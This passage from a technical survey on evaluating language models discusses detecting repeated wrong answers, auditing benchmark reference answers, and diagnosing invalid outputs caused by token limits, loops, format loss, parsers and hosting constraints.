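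This evidence is limited because Hayes and colleagues measured entropy on only one family of trained models, and most of the 106 lost problems did not have near-zero entropy. Reinforcement learning also can't be the only cause. The *REWIND* experiment by Ding and colleagues showed that, even without the extra training, wrong responses from the same starting model tended to have lower token entropy on the questions it rarely solved.

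### Misconceptions and reworded questions

A model can also learn a false belief. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) gives the example of a model stating that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Its authors, Cho, Wu and colleagues, tested detectors on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. On the four models for which they report a comparison, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.60, while probes of the models' activations scored 0.80 to 0.94.

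The probes are not ready to use as they are. Cho and colleagues tested them on answers supplied with the dataset instead of answers the models had written. A probe trained only on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, though training on several datasets together improved scores considerably for the larger models.

Rewording the question is easier and requires only the model's outputs. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 800 financial questions. They altered each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it, adding irrelevant text or reordering its options, making three variants of each kind. They scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1.

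Of the wrong answers, 60% had a consistency of at least 0.8, and in 78% of these cases every variant of the question produced the same wrong answer. Still, from the counts that Zhang and colleagues report, answers with lower consistency were wrong 34% of the time, compared with 6% for the rest. An answer that changes when the question is reworded therefore deserves suspicion, but this test missed most errors because those answers changed too little.

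In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) used a less strict test. They took factual questions that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly and checked whether varying the wording, instructions or sampling settings ever produced the correct answer. At least one variant corrected 62% of the errors. Another 36% stayed wrong and confident under every variant. In the remaining 2%, the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once. About ten paraphrases were enough to sort the errors reliably. Kim and colleagues call errors that stay wrong and confident "confabulations", which is nearly the opposite of how Farquhar and colleagues use the word.

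The 62% overstates what rewording can do for consistent errors. Kim and colleagues included errors that might have gone away if the model had tried again, and they needed the reference answer to recognize a correction. Even on the correctable questions, the correct answer typically appeared for only 13% to 17% of the paraphrases, so it would usually lose a vote if the model kept repeating its mistake. For an evaluator without an answer key, rewording helps mainly by making some hidden errors produce scattered answers.

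Letting the model express doubt had a larger effect. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the share of errors that stayed wrong and confident under every variant fell from 36% to 4%. In most of the other cases, the model now expressed uncertainty at least once. Before relying on this instruction, an evaluator should check how often it makes the model decline questions it can answer.

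### Asking a different model

A second model can reveal a consistent error by giving a different answer. Tan and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-14B made a consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one only 9.6% of the time. However, studies of multiple-choice tests suggest that models share many mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) tested three models on questions about images. There, the figure was 64% to 74%, compared with 26% to 27% when answers to different questions were paired at random.

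These results are compatible because they are measured over different sets of questions. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions on which the first model made a consistent error, including those the second model answered correctly. The higher figures cover only questions that both models got wrong, where having few wrong options makes agreement more likely. Checking with a second model therefore helps mainly when that model can answer the question correctly. If it can't, it may well repeat the mistake.

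This is also why adding more models to a vote can help less than expected. In the Colombian law study, at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models agree more on wrong answers if they come from the same developer or are more accurate.

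Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show how much a different model family can help. Suppose two models accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ. The chance that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors are independent, they will both accept 4% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, this rises to 9.8%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces it to 8.2%, but halving the second model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 6.3%.

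Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models, using two kinds of probe to read each model's verdict from its activations. With one kind, pairing models from different families instead of the same one lowered their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With the other kind, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. An evaluator choosing a second model should therefore care more about its accuracy on the subject than about who made it.

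Showing the model evidence against its answer may also help. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) describes an experiment on medical questions that a model had answered the same way eight times. When the prompt included retrieved evidence against the answer, the majority answer changed in 14% to 26.5% of the cases where it had been wrong and 3.3% to 5.5% of the cases where it had been correct, depending on the benchmark. Telling the model to play devil's advocate without new evidence changed none of the 746 majority answers.

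Most wrong answers also stayed the same in this test, and a change does not prove that the original answer was wrong. Suppose 10% of unanimous answers are wrong, and the evidence changes 20% of these and 4% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 wrong and 36 correct ones would change, so nearly two thirds of the changed answers would originally have been correct.

### Checking the reference answer

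When a model repeats an answer that the benchmark counts as wrong, the error may be in the benchmark. As with problems on which a model scores zero, this becomes more likely as models improve. Benchmark errors also affect estimates of how common consistent errors are. Ding notes that a minority of GPQA-Diamond questions appear ambiguous or mislabeled, which would inflate the 48% error rate for GPT-4.1. On one question with B as the reference answer, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all answered D.

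Agreement between several models is a convenient way to choose which reference answers to check. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) inspected medical questions that twelve models all missed and on which at least eight chose the same wrong option. In the study of questions about images, every readable answer from the three models was the same non-reference option on 134 of 1,500 questions (8.9%). Other researchers had estimated a similar rate of faulty reference answers for the benchmark, but that doesn't show that these 134 questions are the faulty ones.

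Many suspected reference errors turn out to be real model errors. *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university-level problems, used agreement between two Qwen models to look for wrong reference answers that remained after an audit. This produced 168 candidates, but independently working out the solutions to 157 of them confirmed only six faulty reference answers. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a hand check of three GPQA-Diamond questions. One had independent evidence that its reference answer was wrong, another was ambiguous, and the third had a repeated option.

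The reviewer should solve the problem without seeing the model's answer, since a fluent wrong solution may be persuasive. A second reviewer is also worthwhile before anyone changes the benchmark. In the physics audit, two of the eight corrections proposed in the first check were rejected in the second.

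## What produces invalid outputs on hard benchmarks

Invalid outputs are easier to notice than repeated wrong answers, but counting them does not show why the answers are missing. The model may have needed more tokens, got stuck repeating itself, or given its answer in a form the parser can't read. The server may also have stopped it early. Only some of these causes have anything to do with how hard the problem is, and an evaluator can test for each one:

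| Cause | Trace in the saved outputs | Test that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning outgrows the token limit | The output reaches the limit while still making progress | Let the same output continue with more tokens |
| Loop | The output reaches the limit, and the same text or ideas keep recurring | Restart from just before the loop at a higher temperature |
| Lost format | The model ended the output itself, but the required tag or box is missing | Ask it to restate its answer in the required form |
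| Parser error | A person can read the final answer | Rerun a corrected parser on the saved text |
| Giving up | The output ends well below the limit with a partial answer or placeholder | Ask for a shorter form of the same answer |
| Hosting or interface limit | Empty text despite a high token count, or timeouts | Run the same prompt on another host |

The causes can overlap, since a looping output usually reaches the token limit too. Checking the parser first makes sense because it requires no new samples.

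### Reasoning that outgrows the token limit

Models write more on harder problems. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, collected long answers from open-weight models on seven datasets. Answers averaged 286 tokens on simple arithmetic word problems and 2,403 on GPQA, which includes GPQA-Diamond. Reasoning models averaged 4,194 tokens on GPQA, nearly four times as many as ordinary instruction-tuned models. A limit of 4,096 tokens is ample for most ordinary models but below that average for reasoning models.

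Raising the token limit may still leave many outputs unfinished, because some are far longer than average. Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, gave 210 competition mathematics problems to DeepSeek-v4-flash. As they raised the limit, the share of truncated outputs fell from 80% to 50% and then to 31%, and it was still 31% at the final limit of 32,768 tokens. They suggest that truncation depends at least as much on a problem's difficulty as on the token limit.

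With its thinking mode off and a limit of 6,144 tokens, a model gave an answer in 89.3% of its outputs on GPQA-Diamond. From the lengths of these outputs, Bahuguna estimated that 95% would contain an answer if the limit were about 16,300 tokens, and 99.5% if it were about 41,000. Raising the limit from 16,300 to 41,000 would add only 9% to the cost of the run, because most outputs end long before either limit.

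If the model isn't told the token limit, the limit has no effect on the text before the cutoff, so a single run at 32,768 tokens also shows how many outputs would have finished within 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384. If the share of finished outputs is still rising quickly near 32,768 tokens, the limit is too low. If it has leveled off, the unfinished outputs may have another problem, such as a loop.

The most direct way to test a single truncated output is to give the model the original prompt and the partial text and let it continue. A new sample with a higher limit is less informative, because it may follow a different line of reasoning and finish early by chance. Continuing an output requires access to the full reasoning, which many commercial services hide.

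Raising the token limit does not always improve a model's success rate. *Nondeterministic Polynomial-time Problem Challenge* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on NP-complete problems, which have solutions that are easy to check but no known fast method for finding them, such as choosing a small set of points in a network that touches every connection. QwQ-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, reached the 7,500-token limit in 64.5% of cases. Raising its limit to 32,768 tokens did not significantly improve its success rate, even though the original limit looks too low, since DeepSeek-R1 used 10,000 to 20,000 tokens for its correct answers to one of the problem types.

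Despite this result, the extra tokens may still have reduced truncation. If 30 truncated outputs finish under a higher limit and all give wrong answers, the invalid share falls but the success rate stays the same. Evaluators should therefore record both figures at each limit. The 64.5% figure comes from an early 2025 model, so it is weak evidence of how often current models run out of tokens.

Trial runs can also make a token limit look high enough when it is too low. Bahuguna chose a limit of 6,144 tokens after a trial in which all 32 outputs finished. In the full run, the limit truncated 29% of outputs. The trial had used the first eight problems in the benchmark, and outputs on the other problems that the run reached were 70% longer on average. Choosing the trial problems at random would have made such a large underestimate less likely.

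The prompt also affects how many outputs are truncated. In an early experiment by Rashid and Kellis, 38.6% of outputs were truncated when the prompt contained only the problem, compared with 50% to 53% when it also contained other material. Comparing two prompts at the same length limit can therefore partly measure which one makes the model write more.

### Loops of repeated text and ideas

A model that has repeated a passage may become more likely to repeat it again, because its next tokens depend on what it has already written. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys et al., 2020) showed that the probability of a repeated phrase rose with each repetition.

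This explains why a higher token limit may do little to help a looping output finish. Suppose a model repeats a 200-token passage and has a 10% chance of leaving the loop after each repetition. After another 4,000 tokens, only about 12% of outputs would still be looping. But if the chance starts at 10% and halves with each repetition, about 81% would never leave the loop, however high the limit.

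Pipis, Garg and colleagues found in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) that open reasoning models often looped at low temperatures and that larger models tended to loop less. Models trained to imitate a stronger model looped much more than the model they imitated. They attribute this to a failure to learn the next useful step. If that step is hard to learn and returning to an earlier one is easy, the model gives too much probability to going back. Raising the temperature reduced looping, but outputs were still much longer than necessary because the model had not learned the useful step.

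Loops also occur in much newer models. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models on 200 Dutch puzzles, each with three clues to a single word. At the maximum reasoning setting, the smaller model, Luna, ran out of tokens without answering 17 puzzles (8.5%), out of 47 initially marked wrong. The larger model, Sol, failed to answer seven (3.5%), out of 28 initially marked wrong. In most of these cases, the model had been going over the same candidate words without making progress.

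A search for repeated text could miss these loops, because a model can return to the same candidates in different words. Yang and colleagues found a similar pattern in DeepSeek-R1, which kept returning to the observation that one point in a network had many connections. It helps to count the new candidates or intermediate results in the last part of an output. If a long stretch has none, generating more tokens would probably be a waste.

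Literal repetition is easier to detect because a program can flag outputs in which the same passage of, say, 30 words appears three or more times near the end. A person should check some of these, since a legitimate list of moves or cases can also be repetitive. To test whether the loop prevented an answer, the evaluator can cut the text just before the first repetition and sample several continuations at a higher temperature. If most of them finish, the model could reach an answer from that point, though not necessarily a correct one.

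### Losing the required format

A model may finish its reasoning but fail to put the answer where the prompt specified. The instruction may be thousands of tokens back by then, and the model may have learned a different format in training. When Yang and colleagues required answers in JSON, a standard format for structured data, several models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, made formatting errors more often on harder problems. The researchers compare this to people losing track of formatting instructions while working on something difficult.

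In *Limits of Difficulty Scaling*, Yadav, Yadav and Goyal (2026) measured missing answers at each of the five difficulty levels in MATH. They trained three small Qwen2.5 models to put their final answers between two tags, and penalized a missing answer more heavily than a wrong one. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, still gave no readable answer on 12.9% of the easiest problems and 20.2% of the hardest. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the rate was between 3.3% and 8.1% on the first four levels and 18.1% on the fifth. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it was 13.3% on the fifth level.

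Yadav and colleagues attribute these failures to a loss of control over the structure of the answer during long reasoning, but truncation could explain many of them. The limit was 768 tokens, and the two larger models wrote nearly 400 on average at the fifth level. Even with that average, every failed output from the 1.5-billion-parameter model could have reached the limit if the others averaged about 320 tokens. The finish reason for each output would show which explanation is right.

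Structured decoding can prevent formatting errors. At each step, the software removes every token that would break the required format and draws from the rest. Müller and colleagues used it in an experiment where models had to answer with a single letter from A to D. The answer is always valid, but it may not be meaningful. Suppose a model gives the four letters probabilities of 4%, 3%, 2% and 1%, and the remaining 90% goes to other text. Structured decoding rescales these to 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. The invalid share falls from 90% to zero, even though the model's ability to answer the question hasn't changed.

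Müller and colleagues partly guarded against this by choosing, for each model, the prompt that gave the four letters the highest total probability. They treated this total as a sign that the model understood the task. An evaluator who uses structured decoding should also report this total, because it shows how often the software had to override the model.

On problems that require reasoning, structured decoding should begin only when the model is ready to give its final answer. If it applied from the first token, the model would have to answer without reasoning. It also can't help a model that never reaches the final answer, so its effect should be tested separately from that of a higher limit. Suppose 40 of 100 outputs are invalid with the original settings:

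| Token limit | Ordinary decoding | Structured final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 invalid | 32 invalid |
| Higher | 15 invalid | 5 invalid |

In this invented example, the higher token limit alone removes 25 invalid outputs and structured decoding alone removes eight. Together they remove 35, because two more outputs needed both extra tokens to finish and structured decoding to fix their format. The remaining five are probably loops. Testing only the combination would have shown the total improvement but not how much each setting contributed.

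A follow-up prompt can also separate the reasoning from the format. In a second experiment, Müller and colleagues let models write freely, then used another prompt to extract the final number from each response. A follow-up prompt that tests for format loss should include the finished response but not the original problem. Otherwise the model might solve the problem again and give an answer that wasn't in the response.

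### Answers the parser misses or invents

Some formatting errors are too minor to matter to a human reader. Yang and colleagues asked for a JSON answer in a block labeled "json", but QwQ-32B often left out the label. They suspect it had learned from its mathematics training to put answers in a box instead. They changed the parser to accept unlabeled answers from every model, which kept the comparison fair. Most of QwQ's remaining invalid outputs came from unfinished reasoning.

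A loop can also keep a parser from finding a readable answer. In one of their examples, QwQ gave a complete solution and then repeated "Final Answer" and the solution until it ran out of tokens. A parser that takes the last answer would find only the fragment at the cutoff. It should instead take the last complete answer, if the surrounding text presents it as final.

The opposite error is to extract an answer from reasoning that never reached a conclusion. Rashid and Kellis asked the model GLM-5.2 which of ten mathematics problems used the same technique as another problem. When they told it to reason step by step, 63.3% of its 2,000 outputs were truncated, but the parser still found a number in them. The invalid share looked low because the parser counted candidates under discussion as final choices. Rashid and Kellis discarded all the results from this version of the prompt.

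Comparing the share of truncated outputs with the share of invalid ones can reveal this problem. In Bahuguna's run with the 6,144-token limit, 29.1% of outputs reached the limit but only 10.7% had no extractable answer. At least 18.4% were therefore cut off but still yielded an answer, and those are the outputs to read first.

### Giving up or shortening the answer

A model can also stop well before the limit without solving the problem. Yang and colleagues quote an output in which DeepSeek-R1 mentions "the time I've spent" and gives an educated guess. In another, the model avoids checking every connection in a network because that would be "time-consuming". QwQ sometimes guessed and added that an exact answer would require a specialized program.

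When a model gets stuck and guesses, its guess is often in the correct format and so counts as valid. A model that does this will have a smaller share of invalid outputs than one that keeps working until it runs out of tokens, but its answers will probably be more diverse. The same inability to solve a problem can therefore show up as either invalid outputs or diverse answers.

Output length can help identify when a model gives up. As Yang and colleagues made the problems harder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 used more tokens at first, then fewer on the hardest ones. Raising the token limit can't directly help outputs that already end below it. Phrases such as "educated guess" or "the pattern continues" are further evidence, although a model can give up without using them.

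When the required answer is long, the model may know how to solve the problem but not write out the whole answer. An evaluator can test this by asking for a compact version, such as a program that generates a list of moves instead of the list itself. Success on the compact version shows that the model knows a method, but not that it could carry out every step correctly.

People and models can leave an answer blank for different reasons. In van Noord and Voors's study, one participant left 47 of the 200 puzzles blank after failing to think of a good enough answer. The models' empty outputs came from running out of tokens, so they do not show that the models recognized they did not know the answer, even though it is convenient to score both kinds of blank as "no answer".

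### Hosting and interface limits

Reasoning models are expensive to test because they produce many tokens and providers usually charge for each one. In Yang and colleagues' study, o3-mini produced 111 million output tokens and cost $522 in total, while GPT-4o mini produced 9 million and cost $10. Evaluators on small budgets may therefore set token limits that are high enough for ordinary models but cut reasoning models off.

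Bahuguna encountered three different obstacles when trying to test reasoning models on GPQA-Diamond through a hosted service:

| Model | Result | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | No outputs | The provider did not offer it on a pay-per-token basis |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Answers in 64.6% of outputs at 16,384 tokens | Too many missing answers for a fair comparison |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Too few answers even at 8,192 tokens | An adequate limit would have exceeded the budget |

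The developer of Qwen3.5-9B recommends allowing 32,768 tokens for general questions. Turning off the model's thinking mode reduced its average output from the full 2,048 tokens allowed to about 1,535, but this removes the reasoning that the experiment was meant to study. All three models have downloadable weights, so someone with their own hardware could test them without paying per token. Because Bahuguna's budget limited the length of the outputs, the failures don't show whether the models could solve the problems.

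Hidden reasoning can make the cause of an invalid output harder to see. Some services count it toward the output limit but return only the final answer, so a model that reaches the limit while still reasoning appears to return nothing. This happened twice in Rashid and Kellis's project before they corrected the settings. Comparing the number of tokens billed with the length of the visible text quickly reveals the problem.

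A model may need a large token budget even when the answer is very short. When Rashid and Kellis asked DeepSeek-v4-flash to pick one of ten problems, it had produced no visible answer after 24,000 tokens and 227 seconds. Claude Haiku 4.5, which answered without extended reasoning, had less than 1% of its outputs truncated on the same kind of task. Truncation rates therefore depend on the model, the task and the settings, and there is no single rate for "frontier models".

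If the evaluator also sets a time limit, a slow server may raise the invalid share even when the model and token limit are unchanged. A server that generates 100 tokens per second can produce 12,000 in two minutes, but only 3,000 if heavy use makes it four times slower. Rashid and Kellis abandoned one run after a shared server slowed down by this much. Logging the time and speed of each request makes these failures easy to separate from others.

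### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

*The Illusion of Thinking*, published in June 2025 by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, started an argument about several of these causes. They tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on increasingly large versions of four puzzles. Accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain size. Near that point the models also began to use fewer reasoning tokens, although they were well below their token limits. Shojaee and colleagues saw this as evidence of a fundamental limit on the models' reasoning.

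One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, and the models had to list all of them. Ten disks take 1,023 moves, and 15 take 32,767.

Alex Lawsen responded with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short comment that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a coauthor. It argued that the models had run into output limits and sometimes wrote that they were shortening the list to save space. When Lawsen asked for a program that would print the solution for 15 disks, several models wrote one in under 5,000 tokens. The test was small and informal, and the program is a standard exercise that probably appeared in their training data.

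Output limits can explain only part of the collapse. At about ten tokens per move, a list of moves for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and one for 13 takes 82,000. Claude and DeepSeek-R1 were limited to 64,000, so failure at 13 disks or more was unavoidable. But accuracy was already close to zero at ten disks, where the list takes only about 10,000 tokens. The first version of Lawsen's comment put the limit at seven or eight disks because it assumed that the number of tokens grows with the square of the number of moves, but for a simple list it grows only in proportion to the number of moves.

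The position of the first mistake can also help rule out a cutoff. Shojaee and colleagues reported that Claude got up to about 100 moves right in the Tower of Hanoi before going wrong. A list of 100 moves takes only around 1,000 tokens, so a cutoff can't have caused a mistake at that point.

Accuracy can collapse suddenly even if the model does not stop reasoning at a certain puzzle size. The number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, so a small, constant error rate per move is enough to make accuracy fall sharply. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete the puzzle without an error 77% of the time with eight disks, 36% with ten and 2% with 12.

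Lawsen's other, stronger objection concerned the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left together. The larger versions had six or more pairs and a boat for three, which made them impossible to solve, so the models scored zero on them.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) tested both objections. Models solved solvable River Crossing puzzles with more than 100 pairs, but they still struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when they could work through it in stages. Impossible puzzles accounted for much of the apparent failure on River Crossing, but output limits did not fully explain the results on the Tower of Hanoi.

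Every problem in Yang and colleagues' benchmark has a solution, and most answers are much shorter than a list of a thousand moves, so neither of Lawsen's objections applies with much force. The models' accuracy still fell steeply as the problems grew, and some models again wrote less on the hardest ones. This separate evidence supports the view that models of that generation sometimes stopped reasoning too early.

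A later experiment showed that the results depended heavily on asking for the whole solution at once. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues gave a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, a method for the Tower of Hanoi and asked for one move at a time. They sampled several answers for each move, discarded any that were too long or in the wrong format, and chose among the rest by voting. The system solved the 20-disk puzzle, making all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake.

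## What the share of invalid outputs says about solvability

The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi was about what a missing answer means. An invalid output is evidence that the model can't solve the problem only if it is a failed attempt, in which the model had enough room to reach an answer but didn't. It can also be an interrupted attempt, which would have ended in an answer if the limit had been higher, or a measurement fault, in which the model gave an answer but the parser failed to extract it.

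Some missing answers look like failed attempts. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) reports that, on tasks beyond their estimated capacity, models used a median of about 2,100 reasoning tokens for correct answers, 2,700 for wrong ones and 6,400 for outputs with no answer. Nearly all the outputs with no answer ended at the token limit. But they were typically about three times as long as correct ones, so the token limit was probably not the main problem.

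In other tests the limit is clearly to blame. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives results for the same test at several limits:

| Token limit | Truncated outputs | Correct outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

An evaluator who stopped at 256 tokens would have concluded that the model fails about half the questions.

### Bounds when outputs are truncated

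Suppose c of n outputs are correct and u reached the limit without giving an answer. If all u would have ended in wrong answers, the share correct is c/n. If all would have been right, it is (c + u)/n. With unlimited tokens, the share correct therefore lies between

c/n and (c + u)/n

With no correct answer and five truncated outputs in 16 samples, the range is 0 to 31%.

This assumes that the finished answers stay the same, which is reasonable if the model continues the same outputs but not if it generates new samples to replace them. Answers that fail to parse also belong in u until someone has read them.

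The range covers only these 16 samples, so the model's pass rate is more uncertain. If the five truncated outputs count as failures, the 95% upper bound on the pass rate is 17%. If the evaluator drops them, leaving 11 failures in 11 samples, the bound is 24%. If all five are counted as correct, it is 55%. A report of "0 correct in 16 samples" could describe any of these cases.

Neither counting truncated outputs as wrong nor dropping them gives the right figure in general. With the 512-token limit in the table above, counting them as wrong gives 92.0%, and dropping them gives about 94.9% if none was marked correct. The score with a 1,024-token limit was between the two, at 93.2%. If the answers that finished within 512 tokens stayed the same, about 40% of the outputs that finished only with the higher limit were correct, a much lower share than among those that finished within 512 tokens.

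Outputs that finish early tend to come from easier problems, so dropping the rest can make a model look much better. In a trial run that Rashid and Kellis discarded, one version of the prompt had a recorded accuracy of 63.6%, but 82.9% among complete outputs. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that, on the grade-school problems of GSM8K with a limit of 512 tokens, 99.0% of finished outputs were correct, compared with 31.8% of truncated ones. The researchers had recovered partial answers from the truncated outputs where they could.

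The bounds cover only outputs that the model might have finished under a higher limit. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports that after Olmo-3-7B was trained further on examples without reasoning, 78.9% of its outputs on GSM8K stopped in the middle of the reasoning. The model ended these outputs itself, before reaching the limit. On chemistry questions, 41.8% of outputs were incomplete, and nearly all of those had reached the limit. The GSM8K problems are easy for models of this size, so the missing answers are evidence of damage from the training and show very little about the problems.

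### Forcing an answer from unfinished reasoning

An evaluator who can't raise the output limit can ask the model to answer from what it has written so far. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) tested this on problems that models had already solved. Given the first 75% of their original reasoning, the models still answered over 90% of these problems correctly. They answered about three quarters correctly when given half of the reasoning, and nearly half when given a quarter. An interrupted attempt at a solvable problem therefore often contains enough to produce the answer, but the evaluator doesn't know how far through its reasoning the model was when the output was truncated.

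A correct forced answer may also be a guess, especially on a multiple-choice test. If a different model reads the reasoning and gives the answer, there is a further problem, because that model may have been able to answer correctly without the reasoning. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, a small decision model called Jev, which picks an option without writing anything, averaged 68.0% over five benchmarks from the questions alone, while the reasoning models averaged 65.5% when forced to answer after 500 tokens. To find out how close the tested model was to solving a problem, the evaluator should force the answer from that model and compare it with the answer the same model gives without any reasoning.

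### Giving truncated outputs a second chance

The same study has some of the best evidence on what a truncated output means, although that was not its main subject. Seven reasoning models answered questions from five multiple-choice benchmarks once each, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. Of 15,385 outputs, 416 (2.7%) reached the limit or lacked a valid answer for another reason. The researchers reran these with a limit of about 64,000 tokens. Eight of the new requests failed, and 341 of the other 408 (84%) produced a valid answer.

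| Benchmark | Average accuracy | Outputs from reruns | Reruns with a valid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 88.3% | 113 of 1,382 (8.2%) | 88 (78%) |
| SuperGPQA | 66.3% | 154 of 3,496 (4.4%) | 127 (82%) |
| MedXpertQA | 48.9% | 85 of 3,500 (2.4%) | 77 (91%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 86.1% | 41 of 3,499 (1.2%) | 35 (85%) |
| MedQA | 95.1% | 15 of 3,500 (0.4%) | 13 (87%) |

SuperGPQA covers graduate-level subjects, and the two benchmarks whose names begin with "Med" are medical. The last column adds up to 340 instead of 341 because one missing answer came from an output that was not a rerun, and the published counts don't show which benchmark it belongs to.

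GPQA-Diamond had the most reruns, although models failed most often on MedXpertQA. They got about half the MedXpertQA questions wrong but rarely ran out of tokens on them. On GPQA-Diamond, they ran out more than three times as often, even though they answered nearly nine in ten questions correctly. A medical question that depends on knowing a fact may give a model little to work through, while a physics problem can keep it calculating for a long time whether or not it reaches the right answer.

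The paper does not report how many of the 341 answers were correct, but its other figures imply a minimum. Qwen3.8 Flash gave valid answers to 189 GPQA-Diamond questions, and 17 of these were wrong. Twenty-five of the 189 came from reruns, so at least eight of those 25 were correct. The same calculation gives at least three of 14 for GLM-5.3 Flash. For every other combination of model and benchmark, the minimum is zero. The true numbers are probably much higher, because they would be this low only if as many of the wrong answers as possible came from reruns.

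So at least some truncated outputs came from questions the model could answer on its next attempt. The extra tokens may not be the reason, since each rerun was a fresh sample that might have finished within 32,000 tokens anyway. Rerunning some of these questions at the old limit would have separated the effect of more tokens from that of a second try. The 67 reruns that still gave no valid answer are stronger candidates for failed attempts, but two tries are very few to judge by.

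### How many failures are invalid at all

Even if every invalid output were a failed attempt, the invalid share would miss most failures. These are the shares of wrong or missing answers that were invalid in Althoubi's four tests of models with reasoning on, calculated from the published rates:

| Benchmark | Failures that were invalid outputs |
|---|---|
| AMC | 15–37% |
| AIME | 25–35% |
| MATH-500 | 7–11% |
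| GPQA-Diamond | Under 1.5% |

The share of invalid outputs can help identify some competition problems that a model cannot solve, but on GPQA-Diamond almost every failure was a complete, readable wrong answer. The invalid shares on GPQA-Diamond were 10% and 11% for the two Gemma models, mainly because the grader could not match some computed values to an option.

*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (2025) found similar evidence in a different kind of task, tracing connections through networks of points. Accuracy collapsed as the problems grew, and the paper's analysis ruled out token limits as the cause.

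Truncation does not always increase with difficulty. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), GPT-5 added binary numbers of different lengths, and 3% to 25% of its outputs ran out of tokens, depending on how the problem was written. This happened most often at intermediate lengths. Dropping the truncated outputs would have raised accuracy at some of those lengths by up to 58 percentage points. An evaluator who used truncation to measure difficulty would have ranked the intermediate-length problems as the hardest.

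A model can leave many questions unanswered and still do well on the rest. In *Seeking in Space*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had models explore images of indoor scenes before answering questions about them. They counted a question as unanswered if the output was truncated or the model declined. GPT-6.1 Terra attempted 61% of the answerable questions and scored 87% on those, while Claude Opus 5.5 attempted all of them and scored 79%. Liu and colleagues report both figures for each model and leave a setting out of the ranking if more than 15% of its responses were truncated or overflowed the model's context.

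Invalid outputs count as wrong, so the invalid share partly determines the pass rate it is being tested as a predictor of. If 12 of 16 outputs are invalid, the measured pass rate can be at most 25%. A high AUROC may reflect only this arithmetic. A fairer test would check whether the invalid share predicts errors among the valid outputs, or which problems stay unsolved after the limit goes up.

### Why a new token limit changes the flag

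*The Coupling Tax* defines the truncation rate at a limit b as the probability that an output's natural length L is greater than b:

truncation rate = P(L > b)

Because outputs cut off at the token limit count as invalid, the share of invalid outputs depends on the limit as well as on the problem. Suppose an evaluator flags any problem with at least 30% invalid outputs. If half of a model's outputs on a problem would run past 8,000 tokens and a tenth would run past 32,000, the evaluator would flag the problem at the 8,000-token limit but not at the 32,000-token limit.

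*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) cut a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's output limit from about 8,000 tokens to 2,048. This truncated 93.3% of outputs, including essentially all those on AIME and AMC, and average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%. Since fewer than 7% of outputs finished, most of the correct answers must have come from truncated ones. Versions of the model trained to reason more briefly used about 2,000 tokens on average and stayed within 1.4 points of the original accuracy. Most of the truncation at 2,048 tokens therefore came from the original model's wordiness rather than from problems it couldn't solve.

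An invalid share therefore means little without the limit that produced it, and neither does a cutoff based on it.

### Output length as a signal

The invalid share measures only how many outputs ran past the limit. Output length is more informative, takes no extra computation, and is available for every sample, valid or invalid. Longer outputs are usually more likely to be wrong. In Althoubi's data, length predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.97 on open-ended mathematics and 0.52 to 0.80 on multiple-choice questions.

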